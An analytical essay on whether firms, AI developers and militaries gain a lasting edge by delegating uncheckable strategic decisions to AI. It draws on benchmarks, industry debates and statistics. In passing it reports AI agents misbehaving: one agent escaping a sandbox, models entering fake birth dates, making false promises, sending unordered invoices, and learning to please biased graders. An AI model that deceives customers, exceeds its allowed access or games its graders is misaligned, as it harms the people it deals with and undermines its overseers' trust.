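# Does Handing Uncheckable Strategic Decisions to AI Early Give a Lasting Competitive Edge?

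## The claim and the conditions it needs

Companies, AI developers and governments face strategic decisions, such as which market to enter, which line of research to fund or which weapons to buy. People have long used computers to inform such choices. More capable AI systems make it possible to put the system's own choice into effect without a person reconsidering it. Some writers and officials think that whoever does this early will get ahead of competitors who hesitate. The claim is that an actor that lets AI make its strategic decisions before its rivals do will gain a lasting advantage over them, even though nobody can check whether the decisions are good.

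The claim would be fairly ordinary without its last clause, since few people doubt that a firm can profit from a tool it has tried and found to work. Here the firm has to rely on the AI without finding out whether it works. Anyone who believes the claim has a reason to do so early, perhaps before they would otherwise think it safe.

### Terms

Suppose a firm that makes water pumps has the money to enter one new country, and its managers have narrowed the choice to Brazil and Indonesia. They *delegate* the decision if they let an AI system's choice take effect without deciding the question themselves. For example, the system picks Brazil and the firm leases a warehouse there. This is still delegation if a manager signs the lease but would sign whatever the system proposed. If the managers ask the system which country is better and then make up their own minds, they are taking advice.

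An *uncheckable decision* is one whose quality nobody can establish when it is made, and often not afterwards, because the results come slowly, depend heavily on chance, or are never compared with the alternative. Choosing which country to enter is an example. An *early adopter* is a firm that delegates such decisions to AI before most of its rivals do. A *follower* waits to see how early adopters fare, then delegates later or not at all. A *lasting edge* is an advantage that remains after rivals have had the time and means to copy its source. A firm that does well in Brazil for two years, until a competitor buys the same AI system and opens a warehouse nearby, has gained something but does not have a lasting edge.

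### Grades of checkability

People can check some AI output immediately. A proof-checking program verifies a mathematical proof line by line, and a test suite shows within minutes whether code passes its tests. If the pump maker has AI write its warehouse software, it will soon learn about most of the bad results.

Forecasts take longer to check. Suppose the system puts a 70 per cent chance on Brazilian pump sales rising next year. A year later the managers will know whether sales rose, but they can learn little about the system from one result, because an event with a 70 per cent chance still fails to happen three times in ten. After a few hundred forecasts, they can see whether the events the system rated at 70 per cent happened about seven times in ten, and whether it forecast better than their own sales department.

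Nobody can properly check a firm's choice to enter Brazil rather than Indonesia. That would require comparing what the firm earned in Brazil with what it would have earned in Indonesia, and the accounts will only contain the Brazilian figure. A profit or loss in Brazil therefore doesn't show whether the choice was right. Repetition helps less than it does with forecasts, because a firm enters a new country only a few times in a decade, under different conditions each time.

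Real strategies mix these grades. The decision to enter Brazil rests on forecasts of sales and exchange rates that the firm can score, and a poor record on those would be a good reason to distrust the larger choice. A good record is weaker evidence for trusting it, because the system may forecast sales in both countries well and still overlook a third country, or accept a risk of bankruptcy that the owners would have refused.

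### Who holds the claim, and how strongly

In *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, a February 2026 post, Greenblatt and Stastny of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research come close to making this claim. They write that as AI systems improve, it becomes "increasingly uncompetitive and infeasible" to avoid deferring to them on more and more decisions. The deference they describe goes further than the pump maker's delegation. In full deference, AI systems do nearly all the work of building their successors, manage outside risks and make the strategic decisions, while people no longer have safeguards that would hold if the systems turned against them. This is a *handoff*, an AI developer's transfer of most research and strategic decisions to its AI systems. They also allow for partial deference, and for deference on some tasks while people keep control of others.

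The AI systems that Greenblatt and Stastny would defer to must do well on messy, conceptually confusing work that people cannot effectively check, and must make good strategic choices where feedback is poor or absent. But their post is mostly about how to make deference safer, and it takes competitive pressure as a premise. That premise is weaker than the claim of a lasting edge, because it concerns only the disadvantage of not deferring. A firm without email could hardly compete today, but having email gives no firm a lasting edge. Greenblatt and Stastny also think that deferring in a rush carries huge risks, and they would much prefer more time for safety work. They suggest that if AI systems were safe to defer to on everything except strategy, people might keep making the strategic choices until later systems could take them on.

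Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues make a broader version of the claim in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people might lose influence over society without a sudden AI takeover. They expect decision-makers at every level to come under pressure to reduce human involvement, and those who give way eventually to displace those who resist. They present this prediction as a warning, and it assumes that machines will be the more competitive choice in almost every social function, including decision-making, which is much of what a sceptic would want to see shown.

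Supporting the transfer of decisions to AI does not always mean supporting an early transfer. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that it is very important to hand most high-stakes decisions to AI, but the subtitle adds the condition that the systems must first be aligned, coherent and well tested. The pseudonymous blogger wrote the guest post as a visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought.

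The closest thing to an official endorsement comes from the US military. The Department of War (2026), as the US defence department now calls itself, set out its AI strategy in a memo of 9 January 2026. Under the heading "Speed Wins", the secretary, Pete Hegseth, told senior leaders and commanders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". An AI system is aligned to the extent that it pursues the objectives people intended. Hegseth also wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and he set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with power to waive any requirement not set by statute. The department's press release, *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*, omits the sentence about alignment but keeps the emphasis on speed. "Speed defines victory in the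 AI era," said Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

Hegseth was writing about fielding AI in general, including office assistants, not about uncheckable decisions in particular. The most relevant of the memo's seven lead projects is Agent Network, which is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, from campaign planning down to the "kill chain", the steps between finding a target and striking it. Decision support is advice as long as commanders still decide, but battle management could become delegation, depending on how much commanders leave to the agents.

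Hegseth's case for speed also depends on feedback. He wanted units to try AI tools in the field, report back within days and receive updates faster than an enemy can adapt. A later Navy strategy, which The Decoder described in *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*, repeats the trade-off between slowness and imperfect alignment and relies on the same reasoning. Its drafters expect the force that learns fastest to dominate a long conflict with many rounds of learning. This is plausible for software that a crew can try and have fixed within a week. It is much less plausible for choosing one campaign over another, because there is little feedback to learn from.

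Commentators outside the department disagree about the trade-off. In March, the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) called the urgency appropriate but added that alignment will only grow more important. Abou-Elias and Hartung, in *The Pentagon's AI Surge is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy*, object that the department measures success by the rate of adoption and not by reliability or performance. Their objection is fair to the memo's passage on speed but less fair to the memo as a whole, because Hegseth also orders measures of "mission impact" and ties future funding to them. The critics have a stronger case on testing. In a speech that Lopez reported in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth listed test and evaluation among the areas where the department would remove barriers. Looser testing would leave commanders knowing less even about the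 uses of AI that they can check.

### The dispute of November 2026

In late 2026 the leaders of the main AI companies argued in public about how much people should let AI decide. On 25 November Mills (2026) described the views of some employees at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*. According to her sources, they had come to think that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. By her account, they reason that once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to let it decide becomes irrational, just as people should drive less once the statistics show that self-driving cars are safer.

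This argument is about decisions whose results people can check, for example by counting accidents per mile. No one can count the wars that a different strategy would have avoided. Mills collected past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and one of them does make a competitive argument. In February 2026, Amodei said that fully autonomous weapons may eventually be needed to defend democracy if adversaries deploy them first. That remark supports only keeping up with a rival who has already moved.

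Amodei answered within hours. As Castro reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026), he called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI, and said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes. Axios stood by its report. Amodei also distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. The pump maker's decision fits neither description well, because choosing a market is not government and does not end in a product that someone can test. The same is true of many of the decisions at stake for firms and AI developers.

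Other executives objected to the whole direction. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Amodei replied that unnamed rivals were using phrases about human control to position themselves commercially and politically, without much changing what they build. Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman sided with Amodei on this, as Constantin reported in *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (2026).

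Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had already named this belief the "silent consensus". In an October lecture at Harvard, which he published the next month as *The Silent Consensus* (2026) and as his own view, he said the AI industry expects AI to take increasing control of companies and governments. He said people share this expectation because they think the outcome is inevitable, whether or not they think it is good. Ball rejects it. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he argued that if believers had known five or ten years ago what today's systems can do, they would have predicted far more joblessness than there is. That is evidence against a fast displacement of workers, but only indirect evidence about whether people or AI make better strategic decisions. Ball granted that he could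 turn out to be wrong, and said the picture would change if autonomous AI companies began to beat human competitors.

On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control over its future. Constantin reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that they want AI developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, partly so that cautious developers do not fall behind. As an example, they cited OpenAI's own pause in September, which came "at a real competitive cost". The company stopped training and testing its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a sandbox, an isolated training environment.

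Two of the most prominent opponents of a handover accept that cautious developers fall behind when others are not cautious. But the loss they cite came from a pause in training, so it does not show how much a developer loses by having humans make strategic decisions. Their remedy also depends on rivals keeping to the limits, and Altman and Brockman did not say who would check this or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

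### Five conditions

For early delegation to give the pump maker a lasting edge, five things have to be true.

1. The AI's judgment is better than that of the managers it replaces, on this kind of decision. Speed counts towards this: a choice no wiser than theirs, but ready in a day when they would need three months, can still be an improvement.
2. The firm can tell that the judgment is better, or it is lucky. It could buy several AI systems and use each of them on many decisions, and some of those combinations will be bad. Greenblatt and Stastny would test systems where people can check the results and then try to establish that good performance carries over to the rest. Without something of the kind, a firm that delegates the right decision to the right system has merely guessed well. It may even settle into a *self-confirming equilibrium*, in which every forecast about Brazil comes true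 and nobody discovers that Indonesia was better.
3. The gain lasts. Brazilian demand might be a two-year boom. A more durable gain could come from *preemption*, where acting first takes something that rivals can then no longer get, such as exclusive contracts with the best distributors.
4. Rivals fail to catch up. Followers benefit from *information spillover*, which is what they learn for free by watching how an early adopter fares, and they may be able to buy a better AI system a year later for less money.
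5. The firm survives its errors. One sufficiently bad choice can mean *ruin*, a loss so large that the firm leaves the competition and cannot recover.

The claim fails if any one of these five conditions fails. Better judgment does little for a firm that trusts it on the wrong decisions, and a firm that does everything right for six years and goes bankrupt in the seventh has no edge. The probability that all five conditions hold is the product of the probability of each, given that the earlier ones hold. If each of those probabilities is 80 per cent, the probability that all five hold is about 33 per cent (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). These numbers are only illustrative, and the conditions may support one another. For example, a system with much better judgment would probably also make fewer ruinous errors. Still, evidence for one condition, such as a contest in which AI outperforms managers, leaves most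 of the claim untested. Firms may also be able to get some of the gain from AI advice alone, with managers still making the decisions.

### A winner who delegated, and a good bet

"Someone who delegates will win" can be true even when "delegating is a good bet for you" is false. Suppose there are a hundred pump makers, each worth $100 million. Fifty choose their own markets and stay at $100 million. The other fifty delegate the choice to AI, and each has a one-in-ten chance of growing to $500 million and a nine-in-ten chance of shrinking to $50 million. On average, a delegating firm ends up with 0.1 × 500 + 0.9 × 50 = $95 million, less than the $100 million it would have kept by not delegating. Yet if the firms' fortunes are independent, the chance that at least one of the fifty reaches $500 million is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or more than 99 per cent. The largest firm in the industry will almost certainly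 be one that delegated, so people who study only that firm will conclude that delegating is a good bet.

The result depends on the fifty adopters' outcomes being independent. If all fifty rely on the same AI model and enter the same country on its advice, they may succeed or fail together, and the chance of seeing any winner falls towards one in ten. If they fail together because they use the same or similar models, which is called a *correlated failure*, the cautious half of the industry would be ahead.

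Conversely, delegation might improve every firm's decisions by the same amount. Each firm would then be right to delegate, and would fall behind if it stopped, but none would have a lasting edge. Kulveit and colleagues predict that those who reduce human involvement will displace those who resist. That prediction is about which actors remain in the end, so it could come true even in an industry where delegating had been a poor bet for nearly every firm that tried it.

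## How good AI's strategic judgment is

Delegation helps a company only if AI makes better strategic choices than the managers it replaces. Researchers cannot test this directly on uncheckable decisions, but they can test AI on related tasks. In 2026 they had AI systems run simulated companies, run real ones for a few days, forecast events, choose experiments and judge research proposals. In general, the easier such a test is to score, the less it resembles the pump maker's choice between Brazil and Indonesia.

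### Simulated companies

In a simulation, anyone can find out how choosing Indonesia would have turned out by rerunning the program with that choice and comparing the final balances.

*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) tested AI agents, which are AI models that act through software tools over many steps. Each agent ran a fictional subscription-software company for 500 simulated days. It started with $1 million and no customers, and its score was the cash it had left at the end. If its cash fell below zero, the company went bankrupt and the run stopped. The agent could set prices, buy advertising, fund research, add server capacity and bargain with large customers. Its customers fell into 26 groups, each with hidden limits on what they would pay and what quality they would accept. The agent had to infer these limits from sales, cancellations, support requests and social media posts.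 Costs often came weeks before the revenue they were meant to produce, and competitors kept raising customers' expectations.

Chen and colleagues ran sixteen models three times each, and 25 of the 48 runs ended in bankruptcy. Only three models finished above $1 million in their best run. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached $12.6 million, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol $11.3 million and Claude Opus 4.8 $2.4 million. Nine others survived at least once but lost most of their capital, and the remaining four went bankrupt every time.

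In the revised paper, a simple program that uses no AI while it runs beat all of the AI models, with $15.8 million. It keeps prices fixed, spends its advertising and product development on a few groups of customers, and adjusts server capacity to recent use. In the earlier results described in The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital*, the program beat nearly all of the models.

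This result is less bad for AI than it looks, because the program had an advantage. Chen and colleagues tried out different settings of its rules and kept the best, while each model had to find a strategy during the run. The program's score shows that the models missed a simple, good strategy, but not that fixed rules would beat AI in a real market, where nobody can try out the settings first.

On the other hand, the published scores overstate the models' typical performance, because each is the best of three runs. GPT-5.6 Sol went bankrupt around day 190 in its other two. If a bankrupt company is worth nothing, Sol averaged about $3.8 million, still nearly four times its starting capital. But a firm gets only one run, and two of Sol's three ended in bankruptcy. Three models never went bankrupt, but the best run among them turned $1 million into $365,000.

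Interim results could also be misleading. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had $6.6 million at one point in its best run but finished with $33,000. An owner checking the accounts at the peak would have had good reason to leave the model in charge.

The score counted only final cash, so an agent lost nothing by letting its customers go once they had paid. Sol had no customers left by day 420, and Opus 4.8 lost all of its customers midway and then mostly protected its cash. Fable 5 kept a smaller customer base into the final week. An owner who wanted the company to still be trading the following year might prefer Fable 5's strategy by much more than the cash balances suggest.

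The scores seem to reflect skill as well as luck. In the first four weeks, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 forecast their cash a month ahead with much smaller errors than three of the weakest models did. They also put more of their advertising money into the channel that worked best for each group of customers, which they had to work out from the data. Fable 5 aimed 88 per cent of its development spending at particular groups of customers, against 11 per cent for Grok 4.20, which never lasted beyond day 59. Such targeting helps in the simulation because the designers made competitors slower to catch up with it, but real competitors may not behave that way.

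The software used to run a model made a large difference to its score. Fable 5 and Sol did worse when Chen and colleagues ran them in their makers' own coding tools, Claude Code and Codex, perhaps because those tools come with instructions meant for software engineering. A firm that chose a model for its score but ran it in other software could get quite different decisions. All the main runs also used the same random seed, the number that fixes a simulation's chance events, so the scores come from only one simulated market.

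### Real businesses, for three days

In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, or MMM-Bench, AI models thought up their own businesses and sold to real customers, whose behaviour was not set by a designer. According to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), three models each started five businesses on 30 November, with $1,000 per business. The models had bank accounts, debit cards, web hosting and email, and were meant to manage without human help. They had to deliver within 24 hours, and were not allowed to approach strangers by email or sell anything a customer could get just by asking a chatbot.

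After 77 hours all 15 businesses had lost money.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0 | $0 | $89 | $18 and $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 11 | $698 | $203 | $95 and $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 1 | $128 | $256 | $130 and $311 |

Astra ranked first by profit without selling anything. It spent only $65 per business on advertising because it had calculated that doing nothing would be most profitable. Leaving the $1,000 in the bank would have left it $89 better off. According to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), a Chinese report on the results, Andon Labs thought Astra had reached its conclusion more from pessimism than from data. Astra may therefore have made the most profitable choice of the three for a bad reason, so its profit ranking doesn't show that its judgment was good.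 No one knows what its businesses would have earned with more advertising, or over three months instead of three days. But Astra clearly made a mistake when it read the delivery rule so literally that it turned away paying customers.

Fable's losses are easier to explain. All of its sales came through Google advertisements, and Faisal reports that 1.7 per cent of clicks led to a purchase, against about 4 per cent for a typical business run by people. Fable's five businesses took in $698 and lost $1,013, so they must have spent about $1,711. At the typical rate, the same clicks would have brought in about $1,640, nearly covering that spending if the extra orders cost nothing to fulfil. By this estimate, most of Fable's loss came from failing to turn visitors into buyers, a problem that a firm can measure within days and try to fix.

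It is harder to tell whether Fable had chosen good businesses. Its shop for same-day funeral programmes took $338 from two sales but made the largest loss of all 15. Three days of trading in the weeks before Christmas are not enough to tell a bad idea from a good one with expensive advertising. The figures also leave out the models' computing costs.

Neon needed the least help from people, but it twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms and promised customers things it did not yet have. Fable refused to enter a false birth date. A score in dollars leaves out this difference, though an owner might well prefer Fable's behaviour even if it reduced sales.

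Two smaller trials by Bottleneck Labs went worse. In *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, the model had 24 hours to expand a working iPhone app with 61 users. It gained five users and no revenue, and it spent $99.50 on testers whom it encouraged to buy the app. In *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each had $300 and 72 hours. None earned anything from a customer, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices for $12,350 for work they had not ordered. The company cancelled the invoices.

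None of these real businesses ran for as long as four days. That is long enough to see whether a model can set up a shop, advertise it and stay honest, but far too short to judge a decision like the pump maker's, which might take years to pay off. Even a model that chose the right country could easily lose money in its first week there.

### Forecasts and experiments

Strategic choices rest on beliefs about the future, and forecasting tournaments measure how accurate such beliefs are. AI does much better in these tournaments. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, AI bots compete with professional forecasters to predict events. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94 per cent of the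 time. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

Individually, people still did better than bots. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, and people took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. Choosing the right bots also mattered, since a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by 12 points. A firm can choose forecasting bots by their past scores, but it has no such record for comparing AI systems on strategic decisions.

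AI has probably caught up with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts, on another forecasting test called ForecastBench (Forecasting Research Institute, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). For some questions, entrants see the current price on a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome, and no entrant has clearly done better than that price. The pump maker would have no such price, because nobody is betting on its sales in Indonesia.

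Tournament questions are also mostly about events that the forecaster cannot affect, while a strategist most needs to forecast the effects of the firm's own actions. An AI system with a good record on elections and exchange rates could still misjudge how a Brazilian competitor would respond to the firm's new warehouse. Tournaments also supply the questions, which a strategist has to come up with.

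Choosing experiments is closer to strategy, because the system has to think of the options itself. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested models on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The models designed experiments and drew conclusions from them, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. This helps separate judgment about what to try from skill in carrying it out. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts, so where the best human attempt needed 100 hours of computing, Opus 5.5 would need about 43. That efficiency has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025.

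This is much better evidence for AI's judgment than the business trials. The standard was high because the model had to beat the best attempt by an expert, not the average one. AI developers also use this skill every day. A developer that let such a model choose its experiments would have good reason to expect to save computing power.

A developer would have weaker grounds for letting the model decide which lines of research to fund for the next two years than for letting it choose the next experiment. The model can use the result of one experiment to choose another, but a line of research that the developer declines to fund gives no result. The tasks in *TasteVal* also need some measure of progress to compare the model with the experts. A developer often has to decide what would count as progress, and that may be the hardest part of its strategy.

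### Judgment that only experts can grade

Nobody can score a research proposal by its results until someone has carried it out, and often not even then. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) therefore compared AI's opinions with those of experts. Models had to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best model agreed with the experts on 60 per cent of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for people and 50 per cent for guessing. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November with newer models, two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

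Even the 60 per cent may be partly luck. Someone guessing at random on 92 pairs would score at least that high about 4 per cent of the time, and the best of several such guessers would do so more often.

There is a deeper problem, which a larger test would not solve. The experts may be wrong. Suppose they pick the better proposal in a share *e* of the pairs and the model does so in a share *a*, and suppose their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the rate of agreement is

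*ae* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *e*).

If the experts are always right, 60 per cent agreement means the model is right 60 per cent of the time. If the experts are right 80 per cent of the time, the same agreement means the model is right about 67 per cent of the time (0.67 × 0.8 + 0.33 × 0.2 ≈ 0.6). If the experts are right only 60 per cent of the time, a model that was always right would also agree with them on 60 per cent of the pairs. A disagreement lowers the model's score by the same amount whether the model or the experts are wrong.

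If two people who agree 77 per cent of the time are equally good judges and make independent mistakes, each is right about 87 per cent of the time. A model that agrees with experts that good 60 per cent of the time would be right only about 64 per cent of the time. But experts in one field read the same papers and often learned from the same people, so they probably share some mistakes. This makes them agree more often without making them more accurate, and asking more experts from the same field would not reveal the shared mistakes.

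Studies of business strategy have the same limit. Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024), in *Strategy Science*, used evidence from a start-up accelerator and a start-up competition and found that language models could generate and evaluate strategies about as well as entrepreneurs and investors. Doshi, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Evaluating Strategic Decisions*, compared how AI models and human experts ranked business plans, with 60 plans in each of two studies. Single AI evaluations were often inconsistent and biased, but combining many of them produced rankings similar to the experts'. Both papers used models several generations old, so current models may do better.

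AI that matches experts would be good enough for a firm that wants cheaper expert advice. But competitors can hire experts too, so a firm that hopes for an edge over them needs AI that is right where experts are wrong. A test that scores AI on agreement with experts would count those correct answers as errors.

### Whether skill carries over

The case for delegating uncheckable decisions to AI therefore depends on its skill at tasks people can score carrying over to those decisions. A board makes a similar assumption when it promotes its best sales manager to run the company.

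Some of the skill that models show on tests probably carries over to strategy, which also requires forecasting, reading data and planning for several outcomes. In CEO-Bench, two of the models that made the most money were also good at forecasting their own cash. Models have also improved at forecasting events and choosing experiments over the same period, which suggests that some of the improvement is general, although developers may have trained them for each skill separately.

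The way developers train AI models is a reason to doubt their strategic judgment. In much of the training, a model attempts tasks and developers reward the attempts that score well. This works well for mathematics and code, because a program can compute the score. For open-ended work, a person or another AI model has to give a grade, and *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (May 2026) warns that such graders make systematic mistakes. Random mistakes would largely cancel out over thousands of grades, but systematic ones all push in the same direction, so a model that learns from the grades also learns to produce whatever the graders overrate.

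If the people who grade plans for entering new countries are too easily impressed by detailed spreadsheets, a model trained on their grades will learn to write them, and its grades will keep rising whether or not it recommends good countries. The pump maker's managers may have the same weakness. They would then find the model's plan for Brazil very convincing even if Brazil were a poor choice.

The contrast between the two tests of research judgment fits this worry. Opus 5.5 beat the best experts at choosing experiments, where results show who chose better, while the models that picked between safety proposals did little better than chance, or worse. But the tasks were different, and some of the disagreement over the proposals may be the experts' fault, so the contrast is only suggestive.

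Results on ordinary office work also give some reason for caution. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's own index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. If high benchmark scores do not guarantee acceptable work on tasks that a colleague can review, they give even less assurance about choices that nobody can review.

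The best counterargument is that scores are rising fast, even on tasks where results come late. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending machine for a year, starting with $500. It has to find suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it, and handle late deliveries and refund demands. GPT-6 Astra leads with an average of $15,515 over five runs, and the top score has risen by about $822 a month. These scores may be somewhat generous. Chen and colleagues point out that an AI model plays the suppliers in the Vending-Bench tests and can reward an agent for promises a real supplier would not believe.

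The human baseline is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* gives a figure of about $63,000, but this is an estimate by the test's makers. At the current rate of improvement, models would need almost five more years to reach it. If an ordinary shopkeeper would actually earn $15,000, models have already reached the human level.

Other business tests compare AI with people even less. The main results of CEO-Bench compare the models with a program and an estimated ceiling of $2.2 billion, but not with human managers. MMM-Bench includes the typical rate at which clicks become purchases, but no group of people started businesses under the same rules. People with $1,000 and 77 hours might well have lost money too. So the losses don't establish that AI has worse business judgment than people, and without a human comparison, neither test can establish that it has better judgment.

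The longest real trial so far is more encouraging. Andon Labs has had an AI agent run a vending machine at Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a year. Its co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026), "I don't actually think humans can do much better." Petersson has an interest in that conclusion, and he was giving an opinion rather than reporting a test against a human shopkeeper. Stocking a vending machine also gives daily feedback, which is one reason an agent could become good at it. Still, the trial lasted more than a hundred times as long as MMM-Bench, and it suggests that losses in the first three days poorly predict how well AI can run a business over a year.

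For a firm considering delegation, the relevant comparison is between AI and its own managers. Even a mediocre AI system could help a firm whose managers choose markets badly, while a firm whose managers choose well could lose by switching to a good one. Few firms know how good their managers are at such choices, because the difficulties that prevent anyone from scoring AI on them also apply to managers.

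## Why adopters struggle to learn whether delegation works

A pump maker would struggle to learn from experience whether an AI system chooses markets better than its managers do. A firm makes few strategic decisions, luck strongly affects each result, and nobody sees what the alternative would have brought. People learn about most tools by making a decision, observing the result and updating their opinion of the tool, and a firm that lets AI set the prices of spare parts can do this thousands of times a year.

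### How many decisions a fair test needs

Suppose, generously, that the firm eventually finds out whether each decision was right. Its managers are right half the time and the AI system is right 60 per cent of the time, which would be a valuable improvement. The firm wants a test with an 80 per cent chance of detecting this gap, and only a 5 per cent chance of reporting a gap if there is none. From each chooser it then needs

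*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385 decisions.

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the two error rates the firm will accept. The middle bracket measures how much the two scores vary by chance, and the last bracket is the gap between them. Because the formula squares the gap, a gap half as large takes about four times as many decisions to detect.

If the AI and the managers each make ten major decisions a year, the test takes more than 38 years. If the firm makes only ten in total and splits them evenly, it takes 77. A firm that already knew its managers were right exactly half the time would need about 194 decisions from the AI, which would take about 19 years at ten a year. By then it would have replaced the AI system many times, so most of the record would come from systems it no longer used.

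If the AI were far better than its managers, a firm could notice sooner, provided the firm could tell right decisions from wrong ones. If the AI were right 80 per cent of the time, 36 decisions from each would be enough, which is less than four years' worth.

A firm usually can't tell whether a decision was right, because it sees only the resulting profit or loss. Suppose the right choice of country leads to a profit 70 per cent of the time and the wrong choice 30 per cent of the time. If the AI chooses correctly 60 per cent of the time and the managers 50 per cent, the AI's choices make a profit in 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54 per cent of cases and the managers' choices in 50 per cent. The ten-point gap in correct choices becomes a four-point gap in profitable ones, and the firm needs about 2,450 decisions from each to detect it. At ten decisions a year from each, that takes 245 years.

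The firm could learn a little faster by having its managers write down what they would have chosen each time. Only the disagreements would help show who chooses better. But if the AI picks Brazil and the managers would have picked Indonesia, the firm enters only one country and can't see how the other choice would have turned out. *Can AI Do Strategy?* (2026), the introduction to a special issue of the journal Strategy Science, makes the same point about the most original strategies. Evidence of their value may take years to appear, and may never appear if the firm does not pursue them.

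For this reason, the essay's prediction about delegation runs against the claim of an early edge. The prediction is that firms will first delegate decisions where they can score the results, limit the damage, state the goal precisely and hold someone accountable. The essay's example is algorithmic trading, where firms quickly handed decisions to machines once a clear measure showed that the machines did better. For slower decisions, it recommends building simulations, benchmarks and audits that give evidence before the results come in. These would spare a firm the 38-year wait only if skill in the simulation carries over to the real decision, which nobody has established. A firm that delegates its choice of markets now does so without the evidence a careful board would ask for.

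Firms may also learn the wrong lesson from the few results they get. In *Superstitious Learning with Rare Strategic Decisions*, Zollo (2009) argued that people misread rare strategic decisions because they cannot tell what caused the outcome, and often cannot tell how good it was. In a sample of US bank mergers, Zollo found that the more managers credited themselves with success in past acquisitions, the worse their next one tended to perform. This effect was stronger in firms with more experience, but weaker where that experience was more varied and firms had systematically written down what they learned. Bocconi University's summary of the work lists entering new markets among the events where trusting experience can do harm.

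The merger data show only a correlation, and confident managers may also have taken on harder mergers. Zollo also did not study AI. But a board that has watched an AI system choose three profitable markets in a row is in a similar position to those bankers. It could easily credit the system with profits that came mostly from a decade of strong demand for pumps.

### How good forecasts can hide a better option

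Even with unlimited time, a firm would not learn how the strategies it passed over would have turned out. *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* (Neshenko and Ryall, 2026) shows this in a formal model of a market in which every firm delegates strategy to its own AI agent. Each agent chooses a business model, meaning a set of activities and the resources that support them. In every period, it goes through four steps.

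1. It starts from a catalogue of all the business models it could put together from its data. The catalogue may contain trillions of entries, but it is finite.
2. It forecasts the results of each. The agent has a list of theories about the market, and each theory gives a probability for every result that a business model could have. The agent weights the theories by how likely it thinks they are and averages their forecasts.
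3. It chooses the business model with the highest forecast cash flow over a fixed number of periods, counting later money for less than earlier money. The firm carries out the choice.
4. It observes the result and updates its weights. If business model *b* led to result *c*, and theory *e* had given that result the probability *e*(*c* | *b*), then the theory's old weight λ(*e*) becomes λ(*e*) × *e*(*c* | *b*), divided by the sum of the same product over all theories. This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities.

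The fourth step uses only the business model that the firm tried. Suppose two theories make identical forecasts for Brazil, but one predicts high profits in Indonesia and the other predicts losses. As long as the firm stays in Brazil, the agent multiplies both theories' weights by the same number after every result. If it started out thinking the pessimistic theory was ten times as likely as the optimistic one, it will still think so however long the firm sells in Brazil.

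Neshenko and Ryall prove that such a market almost surely settles, after some finite time, into an approximate self-confirming equilibrium. Each agent then chooses what is best according to its own forecasts, which are almost perfect for the course it follows. Agents may experiment early on, but they stop once they no longer expect to benefit, which can happen long before they have tried everything worthwhile in the catalogue. The mistaken forecasts that remain are about options nobody tries, so nothing corrects them.

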